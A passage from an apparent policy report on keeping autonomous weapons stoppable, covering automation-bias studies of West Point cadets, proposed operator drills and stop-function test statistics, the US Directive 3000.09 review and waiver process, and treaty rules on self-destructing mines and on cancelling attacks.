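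Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) addressed that last problem in a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, which gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier pictures, where people could check the advice against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. When only trials with wrong advice were counted, and after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

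Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when it was still in testing (4.6%). Civilians barely distinguished between the two. This is encouraging for a syllabus that includes test conditions, since it suggests that future officers will use such information if they get it.

Military education may explain the cadets' lower error rate, but the study cannot show this because the groups differed in other ways. West Point selects its students, the civilians took the test three years earlier, and the cadets got 77% correct in practice, compared with 52% for the civilians. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference in error rates. AI background did not predict errors, so something other than knowledge of AI may be responsible. The test was also a survey, so it did not measure how cadets would perform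 when operating a weapon several hours into a watch.

The researchers report that both groups rejected correct AI advice at similar rates, 44.4% and 45.1%, and conclude that training against overtrust may not reduce distrust. This conclusion is doubtful because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easier pictures each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should be about 524 AI trials in total, and the analysis has 516. If agreeing trials are included, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The figure for wrong advice does not have this flaw, because it counts only switches to the wrong answer.

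### Practising with failures

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research and concluded that automation bias affects beginners and experts, individuals and teams, and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They also found that simple practice does not cure complacency, which arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention.

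That conclusion does not rule out the hope, expressed in the Political Declaration, that training will mitigate automation bias, because training could reduce the bias without preventing it. The West Point results fit both positions, since cadets made fewer errors than civilians but still accepted about one wrong answer in 12.

Letting trainees experience failures seems to work better than warning them. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults for which the aid raised no alarm, while others were only told that this could happen. Those who had experienced missed alarms later monitored the plant more carefully and overlooked fewer faults. But they were no better at checking the aid's diagnoses, and they followed wrong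 ones just as often.

The sample was small and the participants were not operating a weapon, but the result is still a warning for air-defence training. The Patriot crews needed practice with false labels, because a crew that has practised only with missed detections may become good at spotting missiles the system overlooks but remain just as likely to believe the system when it labels a friendly jet a missile.

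How often failures occur in training also matters. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether this was their first or second failure. They found that failures had stronger effects than good experience. Real faults are rare, so most operators will see them only in a simulator. But if half of all simulator runs contain a fault, trainees may learn to stop weapons that are working properly. Instructors can use frequent faults to teach operators to recognize them, then test operators in long sessions where almost nothing goes wrong.

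Training cannot make up for a lack of time to verify targets. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI may propose targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Who gets the blame

A sceptic can argue that training requirements let manufacturers and ministries blame operators for bad design. A warning in a course costs far less than a new display. Once operators have signed a form saying they understand the weapon's limits, investigators can ask why they ignored their training, and the confusing control stays in service. The directive requires an interface that is understandable to "trained operators", so a programme office could respond to a bad interface with a longer course.

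According to Hawley, a single Patriot control both readied a launcher and released its missile. An instructor can warn crews about such a control, but some will forget the warning under pressure.

Good design and operator training are less independent as safeguards than the usual argument for having both assumes. Instructors usually learn about a weapon from its designers, so a fault the designers never thought of will not be in the course. Suppose good design stops 900 of 1,000 faults before they reach the operator. If trained operators catch 60% of the rest, 40 get through, compared with 100 if nobody is trained. But if the remaining faults are ones the designers never thought of, and trained operators catch only 20% of them, 80 get through.

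Some operator failures call for a change in design rather than more training. Training should count as a safeguard only where the operator has the information and time to act, and where other trained people succeed in the same situation. A force can require the manufacturer to change the design if more than one in five qualified operators fail the same part of a drill. A longer course would not count as a remedy. If only one operator fails, more practice is reasonable. The threshold is a judgement, but it gives the people who write the drill a way to find bad design before it comes to light in an inquiry.

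### A drill for an armed drone

A drill can use the drone with six missiles from the earlier example. Suppose the drone selects its own targets and displays each one for 20 seconds before firing. A hold-fire command still takes six seconds to work, so the operator has 14 seconds to notice a wrong target and press the button.

The operator sits at a real control station connected to a simulator and completes 60 five-minute runs over two days. In 20 runs, the software wrongly labels a delivery van as an armoured vehicle. The fault monitor raises no alarm in ten of these. In the other ten, it raises an alarm but recommends the wrong remedy, such as restarting the camera while the missiles stay live. These 20 runs test both kinds of error from the process-plant experiment. The other 40 runs have no fault, but the monitor raises a false alarm in ten of them. The operator does not know the order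 of the runs.

| Measure | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| Time to notice and act | Hold fire within 14 seconds of the van appearing as a target, in at least 18 of the 20 fault runs |
| Wrongful stops | No more than two in the 40 sound runs |
| Failed command, in two extra runs | Use the backup stop within five seconds of the missing confirmation, both times |
| Report | Tell the commander the fault and the software version within 30 seconds of each correct stop |
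| Carrying on | Complete one further run by approving each target by hand, with no attack on a civilian vehicle |

A pause does not count as a wrongful stop if the operator checks the target and lifts the pause within 30 seconds. Otherwise the drill would penalize operators for checking an alarm that is probably false but could prevent a strike on a bus.

A pass is better evidence of an operator's skill when the test includes more runs. An operator who would catch 70% of faults in the long run has less than a 4% chance of catching at least 18 out of 20, while one who would catch 95% has a 92% chance. If the test had only five fault runs and required operators to catch four, the weaker operator would pass more than half the time. The limit on wrongful stops also screens out weak operators, since someone who stops 15% of sound runs has about a 5% chance of staying within it.

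The commander also takes part. Before the first run, the commander receives a plan to use the drone over a market town at dusk, along with a test record that covers only daylight, and must reject or narrow the plan. After the first report of a fault, the commander has 60 seconds to order every drone with that software version to hold fire. Later, a staff officer asks permission to resume because the operator has restarted the drone. The commander fails if they agree before anyone has explained the fault.

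Operators expect trouble in a drill where a third of the runs go wrong, so the unit also needs a test of ordinary vigilance. Within the next three months, each operator works a normal four-hour shift on the simulator, which wrongly shows one van as a target at an unannounced time. One fault is too few to judge an individual operator, but the results from 30 operators are enough to learn a good deal about the unit. If only 18 of the 30 stop the drone within 14 seconds, although all of them passed the main drill, the shift may be too long or the display too easy to ignore. The manufacturer then has to change the display under the one-in-five rule, and the commander should require an operator's approval for each shot until it does.

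## Testing, approval and waivers before fielding

Directive 3000.09 gives senior US officials the power to stop some weapons from entering service. Suppose the US Army wants a loitering munition that finds and attacks armoured vehicles. An operator normally selects each target on a video feed. If jamming cuts the link, the munition's software can select targets itself for up to 20 minutes within a stored search area.

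### Classification

The munition is an autonomous weapon system because it can select targets without an operator, even if crews mostly use its other mode. The Army could not change this by having an operator choose "armoured vehicles" from a menu before launch. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a specific group that a person has selected, such as one formation of tanks, but the Department of Defense does not accept a general class or model of target as a specific group.

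The Army makes this judgement first, because it decides whether to submit the munition for senior review. If it claims an exemption, it should document the reason before development and again before fielding. A working group from the department's policy, testing, legal and other offices can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only if the Army asks, and a programme office that is short of time has a reason not to ask.

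Some weapons are hard to classify. Just Security notes that some are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, and could technically operate without a person. The exemption of semi-autonomous weapons from senior review depends on whether a weapon has a mode in which it is "intended to function" autonomously. The Army could avoid the review by disabling a munition's autonomous mode in software. Commanders would need approval to use that mode later, but a software setting is easier to reverse than the removal of a part. Testers should check whether a unit in the field could switch the mode back on.

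### From a principle to a pass mark

Officials first have to turn the governable principle into something testers can measure. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the writing of "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI, and works with the department's chief AI officer on requirements that put the AI principles into practice. The under secretary also oversees work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy. The directive sets none, so officials have to choose them. For the munition, the result might look like this.

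| Level | Wording | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems | Secretary of defense |
| Directive | Clear procedures to deactivate system functions | Deputy secretary |
| Design requirement (invented) | Block the warhead within two seconds of a hold-fire command, in every operating state | Army programme office |
| Pass mark (invented) | No late or failed stop in 300 trials | Army testers |

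### Review before development

Three officials must approve the munition before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that its design lets people exercise judgement, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and guards against failure and tampering. They also need test plans and a preliminary legal review.

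The cheapest time to find a bad stop function is before formal development. For example, engineers can separate flight control from targeting more easily before production. But formal development starts only after a preliminary design review or comparable milestone, so the Army will already have spent money on the design.

### How many clean trials are enough

Verification checks that the munition meets its written requirements, and validation checks that those requirements suit the job. The directive requires both, along with realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. It does not specify how to test a stop function. The simplest method is to send the hold-fire command many times and count every late or missing response as a failure.

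If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers find the p at which this chance is 5%, because a run without a failure would be unlikely at any higher rate. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

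| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per 1,000 stops at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

The same formula produced the 2,995 firings that a test-range destruct system would need.

A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%. To get back to 1%, testers would need 473 trials in total with no more than that one failure. They have to set the number of trials in advance, because a team that keeps testing until the figures look good will eventually pass a bad munition. If engineers repair the fault rather than run more trials, the earlier trials are weaker evidence, since they tested a different version.

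A strict test also rejects some good designs. A munition with a true failure rate of 0.5% meets a 1% requirement, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. A test of 773 trials that allows three failures gives the same assurance, and this munition would pass it 46% of the time. Manufacturers therefore have reason to want longer tests or a design that comfortably exceeds the requirement.

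The trials need not destroy anything if the munition carries a dummy warhead. One flight could include ten hold-fire commands, so 30 flights would provide 300 trials. But ten commands to one munition on one afternoon are not fully independent, because an unusually good radio would improve all ten results. Engineers can also connect the real flight computer to a simulator and run thousands of trials overnight, as long as live flights confirm that the simulator is accurate.

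### Injected faults and jamming

Fault injection tests whether a munition will stop when something has gone wrong, which trials on a munition without faults don't show. Testers deliberately freeze the main program, feed the camera false images, cut power to a receiver or shift the computed position, then check whether a monitor detects the fault and the hold-fire command still works.

The number of combinations to test grows quickly. Six operating states and five faults make 30 combinations, so 300 trials allow only ten of each. If the system passes all 300, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1% for the whole set but 26% for any single combination. The 1% figure applies to real use only if the states and faults occur in the same proportions as in the test.

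Random testing can miss a rare state. Suppose the hold-fire command never works while several munitions are coordinating an attack, and that state comes up in 0.5% of randomly chosen trials. There is a 22% chance that 300 trials never include it. Testers should therefore test every operating state on the list. Someone other than the designers should choose some of the faults to inject, because designers tend to choose faults they have already guarded against.

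The team has to define success before a jamming test. If the jammer completely blocks the hold-fire command, the munition passes if it searches only inside the stored area and stops searching after 20 minutes. When the link returns, it must obey a new command within two seconds. Testers should also start the jammer halfway through a command, since software that handles a missing message well may fail on a partial one. In a replay test, they resend an old stop command, and the munition passes if it ignores it.

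### New and tired crews

Testers can find out how much training is making up for a poor interface by giving the controls to soldiers who have had only a ten-minute briefing. If most of them find the hold-fire control in time, a trained crew under fire has a good chance of finding it too. The manufacturer's staff are the worst test subjects, because they already know where everything is. Trained crews should also take the test at the end of a night shift, since many will be that tired when they use the munition.

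In testing whether crews can stop a munition, the number of crews matters more than the number of trials each crew runs. Suppose one crew in ten would misread the display and fail to stop it. If testers use three crews for 100 trials each, there is a 73% chance that none of the three would make this mistake. If they use 30 crews once each, the chance is only 4%. The 3/n rule should therefore count crews, so 30 successful crews support a failure rate below about 10%. A test report that gives only "300 clean trials" omits the number of crews, so the trials may have tested the radio well but the operators poorly.

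### Review before fielding

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman approve the munition again before fielding, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. They now have test results, and they check that the training and interface have worked in demonstrations, that engineers can reprogram the munition quickly, and that the Army will monitor it for changes that could cause failures. They also need a full legal review.

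| Step | Who decides | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Army, with advice if it asks | Modes and intended use |
| Review before development | Under secretaries for policy and research; vice chairman | Design, test plans, preliminary legal review |
| Testing | Army, with oversight from the research under secretary and the operational test office | Trials, simulations, cyberattacks |
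| Review before fielding | Under secretaries for policy and acquisition; vice chairman | Test results, demonstrations, monitoring plan, legal review |
| Waiver | Deputy secretary | Request based on urgent military need |
| Later changes | Army, which submits the munition again if they are substantial | Comparison with the approved version, new tests |

Fielding means any operational use, even of a prototype, so the Army could not avoid the review by sending the munition to a war and calling its use there a demonstration. Exercises and experiments do not count as fielding.

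The three officials verify that the deactivation procedures are clear, but the directive does not require them to look at a failure rate for the stop function. They could approve the munition after 30 test trials or 3,000. But testing must be consistent with the harm an unintended engagement could do, so a careful reviewer has grounds to ask how many trials, munitions and crews the testing involved.

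### Exemptions and the waiver

If the Army adapted the munition to protect a base from drone swarms, with an operator supervising, the three senior officials would not have to approve it. Supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles are exempt from the senior review if they target equipment and not people, though they still need testing and a legal review. Patriot's automatic mode seems to qualify, and Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets in 2003.

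If the Army needs the original munition quickly, any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman can ask the deputy secretary to waive the senior review in "cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. With a waiver, the munition must still meet the separate requirements for design and testing. It must have clear procedures for deactivation, but no senior official has to confirm that it does before soldiers use it.

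The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, as recorded in AGORA, now requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of such a waiver, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The weapon could be in combat for a month before the committees hear of the waiver, and the notice gives them no veto. Two earlier laws, listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), require notice within 30 days of any change to the directive and a yearly report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

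### Changes after approval

An approved munition needs two new senior reviews if changes to its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside the original approval. Adding supply lorries to its target library would probably require new reviews, because civilians drive similar vehicles, while adding a second model of tank might not.

The directive leaves "substantially" undefined, and the Army decides whether to submit the new version. The Army might make ten small changes that together alter the munition a great deal. The wording partly guards against this because the new version is compared with the one officials approved, not with the most recent update. But that comparison is possible only if someone keeps a record of what the reviewers saw.

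Smaller changes still require tests of critical safety features. For a new software version, testers should repeat at least the hold-fire trials in the simulator and some of them in flight. The 300 clean trials were of the earlier version, so the Army should not rely on them alone.

### Critics and defenders of the review

In a 2013 review, Human Rights Watch objected that senior officials could override the original directive, that its testing requirements might be impossible to meet, and that other agencies, such as the CIA, did not have to follow it. The organisation has since grown more distrustful, and its *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits as a sign that the Pentagon was "unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards". But that dispute was about a supplier's contract terms, so it is weak evidence of how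 strictly officials review weapons.

Defenders of the process see it as a route to approval. Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the 2023 revision and later co-authored the automation-bias experiments, told Breaking Defense that the revision was "not a major policy change" and was meant to clarify the language. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, some Pentagon leaders had treated the old review as a barrier to developing autonomous weapons at all. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense welcomed the new flow chart and working group, and noted that the revision added no major limits on development.

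Both sides could be right, since a process with few firm limits is easier to work with. The department has not published how many weapons officials have rejected or sent back, which would show how strict the process is in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review. Lawmakers could help answer the question by publishing the number of approvals, rejections and waivers from the yearly report to Congress, without naming the weapons.

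The British Ministry of Defence requires higher-level approval for riskier AI projects. Its policy, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, published in November 2024, covers the ministry's AI in general, including decision-support software that recommends targets. The American Directive 3000.09 leaves out such software unless it is part of a weapon system. Under JSP 936, the ministry's main branches each appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. Getting the right level of approval depends on project teams judging their own risks honestly. Like the American directive, JSP 936 is internal policy that the ministry can change.

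### A smaller test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic testing of US weapons. It approves test plans for major programmes and others it selects for oversight. The armed services run the tests but also want the weapons, so the office is an important outside check.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 people, one of them a senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justified the cut on the grounds that the office did redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons.

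A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found some support for that argument. According to its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the changes streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported GAO's warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

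The Army still has to test the imaginary munition, and a good Army team might do so well, but there is a risk that nobody outside the Army will ask how many crews took part. The office may also have even less money for its work. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, while a Senate committee's draft defence bill would make it responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected.

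### The overdue update

Under the June memorandum, NSPM-11, the Pentagon had until 3 September 2026 to update Directive 3000.09. News and web searches up to 6 December 2026 found no updated text, so it is not known whether the rules on shutdown and training will change. The law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of a new version even if it does not publish it.

In the memorandum, the White House says it wants agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could be a reason to widen the exemptions. It also demands controllable AI, which supports stricter rules, and orders standard testing methods and a training curriculum within 120 days. The testing methods could supply the figures that the directive lacks, such as a minimum number of stop trials.

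Public statements have made the current policy harder to understand. The directive permits autonomous weapons, but a Defense Department official told NOTUS for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, a human operator has always been "in the loop". Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress could usefully put human judgement into law.

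### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The directive may soon have to govern a new kind of buyer, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that it would have "service-like authorities", bring operators and entrepreneurs together to adapt weapons quickly, and move spending decisions closer to front-line units. A memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for initial operations. The command needs legislation, but according to Vincent, the memo says the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

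Fast adaptation helps against an enemy who changes jammers every few weeks, but it puts pressure on the review of later changes. If a unit asks for new targeting software on Monday and wants it by Friday, two rounds of senior approval will look like an obstacle, and the developers will be tempted to call the change minor. Automated tests could run thousands of simulated stop trials in that time, but they could not replace trials with 30 tired crews.

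Ordinary approval may also speed up. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth had issued guidance in November to shorten the process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. Supervised weapons that protect bases from drones can already skip the senior review, so the ordinary process is the main check on them.

The 2023 directive requires the heads of the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies to submit weapons for senior review. The directive applies to all combatant commands, but Special Operations Command is the only one whose head has this duty. If the new command develops its own weapons, the updated directive will need to name the person there who must submit them.

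## Binding rules that already require weapons to be stopped or made harmless

Since 1907, treaties have required some weapons to become harmless under certain conditions. A treaty binds a state until the state lawfully withdraws, whereas the US deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in Directive 3000.09. The oldest of these treaty rules concern mines. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) counts mines that explode on contact as rudimentary autonomous weapons, because whoever lays a mine does not choose what sets it off.

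### Drifting mines and missed torpedoes

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 restricts naval contact mines to protect merchant shipping. The governments that negotiated it considered a ban impossible. Under the convention, an unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it stops controlling it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo once it has missed.

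These rules resemble the lost-link settings of a modern drone. Each requires a weapon to enter a safe state after a specified event that leaves nobody in control of it. Engineers could comply without electronics. For instance, the pull of a moored mine's cable can hold a switch closed, and a spring opens the switch if the cable breaks. The one-hour limit restricts the area at risk. In a current of two knots, a mine drifts about 3.7 kilometres in an hour but 89 kilometres in a day.

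The Convention is much vaguer about mines that stay anchored. States at war need only "do their utmost" to make them harmless "within a limited time", and states with older mines must convert them "as soon as possible". The Convention also applies only if every state fighting in the war is a party to it. According to a legal history, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, it has not strictly applied in any war since 1907, though it has influenced the customary law on sea mines.

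Hague Convention VIII of 1907 does not cover modern mines that react to a ship's sound or magnetism instead of contact. Its rules on mines would therefore not apply to CAPTOR, an American mine that detected submarines by sound and released a torpedo, but the torpedo would still have to become harmless if it missed.

### The 30-day and 120-day standards

States agreed on numerical standards for land mines in 1996, in an amended protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty under which the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons also take place. The strictest standard in *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) applies to anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance.

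No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup called self-deactivation, which permanently disables it when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out. (The AI guidelines use "deactivate" more loosely, for a shutdown that a person can reverse.) With both features, no more than one in 1,000 activated mines may still function as a mine after 120 days.

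For 10,000 activated mines, the limits are as follows.

| Days after landing | Mines that have not destroyed themselves | Mines that still function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 30 | At most 1,000 | At most 1,000 |
| 120 | At most 1,000 | At most 10 |

If 1,000 mines fail to destroy themselves, the backup has to disable 990 of them, but clearance workers still have to treat all 1,000 as live.

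Splitting the task between two devices makes the standard easier to test. By the 3/n rule, engineers would need to test about 3,000 complete mines without a failure to support a failure rate of one in 1,000. If the two devices fail independently, about 30 trials of the self-destruct device and 300 of the backup, all without a failure, give at least as much assurance.

One of the most likely faults also triggers the backup. If the self-destruct device and the fuse share a battery that dies early, the mine cannot destroy itself, but it also cannot detonate when someone steps on it.

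The rules for other mines are looser. Anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand must meet the same figures unless the soldiers mark, fence and guard the area and clear it before they leave. Those duties lapse if an enemy attack forces the soldiers out. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need a backup and an "effective" mechanism that destroys or neutralises them, but only "to the extent feasible", and the protocol sets no figures for them. States could also delay applying the figures to their older anti-personnel mines for up to nine years.

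The amended protocol entered into force in December 1998 and had 107 parties by July 2025, according to the United Nations' *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*. The parties include the United States, China and Russia, so the largest military powers have already accepted a maximum failure rate and a deadline for a weapon that works without an operator. Most states went further in 1997 and banned anti-personnel mines altogether, but those three did not join them.

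### Failure rates in the field

Self-destruct devices have performed worse in war than in tests. In the 1991 Gulf War, before the protocol set its figures, US forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines. The Pentagon claimed a failure rate of one in 10,000, which would have left about 12 mines. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that clearance workers had found well over 1,000 in one of Kuwait's seven sectors.

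Some of those mines may never have armed, and the protocol counts only activated mines. But even 1,000 failures would be less than 1% of the mines, far below the 10% that the protocol allows at 30 days. A mine could therefore fail more than 80 times as often as its owner claims and still meet the 10% limit.

The M85, an Israeli bomblet with a self-destruct device, failed about 1% of the time in tests. After the 2006 war, Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearing charity, studied strike sites in southern Lebanon with weapons specialists and estimated that about 10% had failed there. Testers usually drop new munitions on firm, open ground, but in war old ones may land in mud or catch in trees.

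The protocol requires that mines be "designed and constructed" to meet its figures. A state whose design passed its tests can argue that it complied, even if many more mines than expected survive in the field. The test results also depend on who chooses the test conditions, which would be a bigger problem for software.

### Five criteria for cluster munitions

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions sets no failure rate. It bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions, but exempts a weapon that meets all of these criteria:

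- It contains fewer than ten submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

An inspector can check most of this list by counting, weighing and opening a sample, without running hundreds of trials. But a self-destruct mechanism can be present and still work badly. The first criterion limits the consequences of such failures. If 10% of submunitions fail, a weapon carrying nine leaves about one unexploded on average, while a rocket carrying 600 leaves 60. A cap on the number of attacks a gun can make limits the consequences of its failures in the same way.

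The American bomb with 40 submunitions, which Robert Work cited when he argued against constant supervision, would fail the first criterion. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the Convention.

### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

General IHL contains no rule that mentions an off switch. The closest is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects the victims of international armed conflicts. Under Article 57, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

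The ICRC argues that people can obey this rule only if their weapons are designed to make that possible. Designers should therefore make sure that users can monitor an autonomous weapon, intervene and deactivate it in time. A weapon that doesn't allow this must be able to destroy or neutralise itself, with self-deactivation as a backup.

Jensen (2020), a lawyer who disagrees with the ICRC about human control, supports part of this argument in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*. He argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but not human judgement, and that machines may one day perform this analysis as well as people. Yet he concludes that all autonomous weapons "must have the capacity to cancel or suspend an attack", using evidence from outside or from their own sensors. He considers this at least partly a design requirement. Jensen and the ICRC thus both read Article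 57 as requiring the ability to abort an attack, but Jensen would let the machine make that decision, much as the Defense Innovation Board accepted "human or automated" shutdown.

The counterargument is that Article 57 requires commanders to use whatever control they have over a weapon but does not set how much control the weapon must offer. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, yet the article has not made artillery unlawful. Jensen himself accepts that some attacks cannot be cancelled after launch. He quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who wrote that the inability to abort has been the essence of projectile weapons since someone first threw a rock in anger.

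For a munition that searches for an hour before it dives, the rule's effect depends largely on when the attack begins. If the attack begins at launch, the munition resembles a shell with a very long flight, and the crew need only do what they still can to stop it. If the attack begins when the munition picks a target, it can still be called off throughout the search, and a weapon that no person or system can call off is much harder to justify. Additional Protocol I does not settle the question, but it defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which fits a dive better than an hour of circling. The second reading also suits the purpose of the rule, because far more can change in an hour than during a shell's flight.

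The word "apparent" causes another difficulty, because a commander without a video feed may never learn that a school bus has stopped beside the target. On its own, this sentence would therefore favour weapons that send no information back. Other parts of Article 57 prevent that by requiring attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets and to choose weapons and methods with a view to minimising civilian harm. The ICRC infers that a commander may have to choose a weapon that allows rapid intervention over one that does not. It adds that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse omitting a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon.

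"Feasible" gives states considerable discretion. The amended mine protocol defines it as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including "humanitarian and military considerations". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* records Algeria's declaration, made when it joined Additional Protocol I, that feasibility depends on "the information and means available at the time". A state that had never bought a munition with a data link could argue that it had no means to call off the attack. Even the ICRC describes the duty to cancel as a duty to do "everything feasible", although the treaty's sentence on cancelling does not contain that qualification.

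If a commander near a town could destroy a target with either of two munitions, and only one has a working link, Article 57 favours that one. If jamming has made the link useless, the commander may still be able to use either munition lawfully, for example to search an empty valley for ten minutes. Article 57 therefore gives strong grounds for using an off switch that exists and for preferring weapons that have one, but weaker grounds for requiring one in every weapon. The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about which limits follow from existing law, and this disagreement is one of its reasons for wanting a new treaty.

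### Weapon reviews and instruction

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". For example, a reviewer could conclude that a munition without an abort function is lawful to use over open sea but not over a town, and the defence ministry could write that limit into its instructions for using the weapon.

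The ICRC considers a new review necessary whenever a modification changes a weapon's function or effects, including when machine learning changes how it selects targets. One review of a mine may last for decades, but software that changes every week could need weekly reviews, or at least a quick way to decide which changes require one.

Article 36 is valuable because it requires states to consider whether a weapon can be used lawfully, but each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the results. The article doesn't prescribe tests and, like Directive 3000.09, doesn't specify how reliable a stop function must be, so two honest reviewers could examine the same munition and disagree.

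The Protocol's rules on instruction cover the law but not how to operate or stop a weapon. Article 83 requires states to include the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol in military instruction, in both peace and war. Under Article 87, commanders must make sure their subordinates know their legal obligations, and must prevent and suppress breaches.

These duties arguably imply some technical training, since a person who doesn't know how to stop an attack cannot comply with a duty to stop it. The amended mine protocol comes closer to requiring this explicitly. It requires operating procedures, and training for soldiers "commensurate with their duties and responsibilities", so that they can comply with the protocol. Soldiers who scatter mines therefore need to know about self-destruct times and records. No equivalent clause covers autonomous weapons in general, so the requirement to train their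 operators comes mainly from guidelines and internal directives.

### States outside Additional Protocol I

Several states that build or use advanced weapons are not parties to Additional Protocol I. The Dutch Treaty Database shows that the United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and the database does not list India, Israel or Türkiye. The treaty therefore does not bind the United States, which wrote Directive 3000.09, or Israel, where the Harpy was developed. China, Russia, Ukraine, France and the United Kingdom are parties.

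Customary international law may fill part of the gap, because it binds states that have not joined a treaty. The ICRC regards the duties to take precautions and to cancel unlawful attacks as customary. It is more cautious about weapon reviews, describing Article 36 as an obligation of the Protocol's parties while stressing that reviews are important for every state.

Not every government accepts that the rules bind non-parties. In September 2026, Türkiye told the Geneva meeting that each state should conduct legal reviews according to its own obligations. It also warned, according to a United Nations transcript, that accepting the meeting's text would not mean recognising its rules as settled customary law. But Pakistan, which is also not a party, supported the review obligation as drafted and considered reviews of later modifications more important for autonomous systems than for any earlier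 weapon.

In the United Nations transcript, the United States delegate noted that some rules apply only to particular technologies, such as mines, while the rules on attacks apply to any technology, including autonomous weapons. The mine standards can contain figures partly because they describe one kind of object, whereas Article 57 has to cover weapons as different as a rifle, a missile and a swarm.

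### Checking mines and checking software

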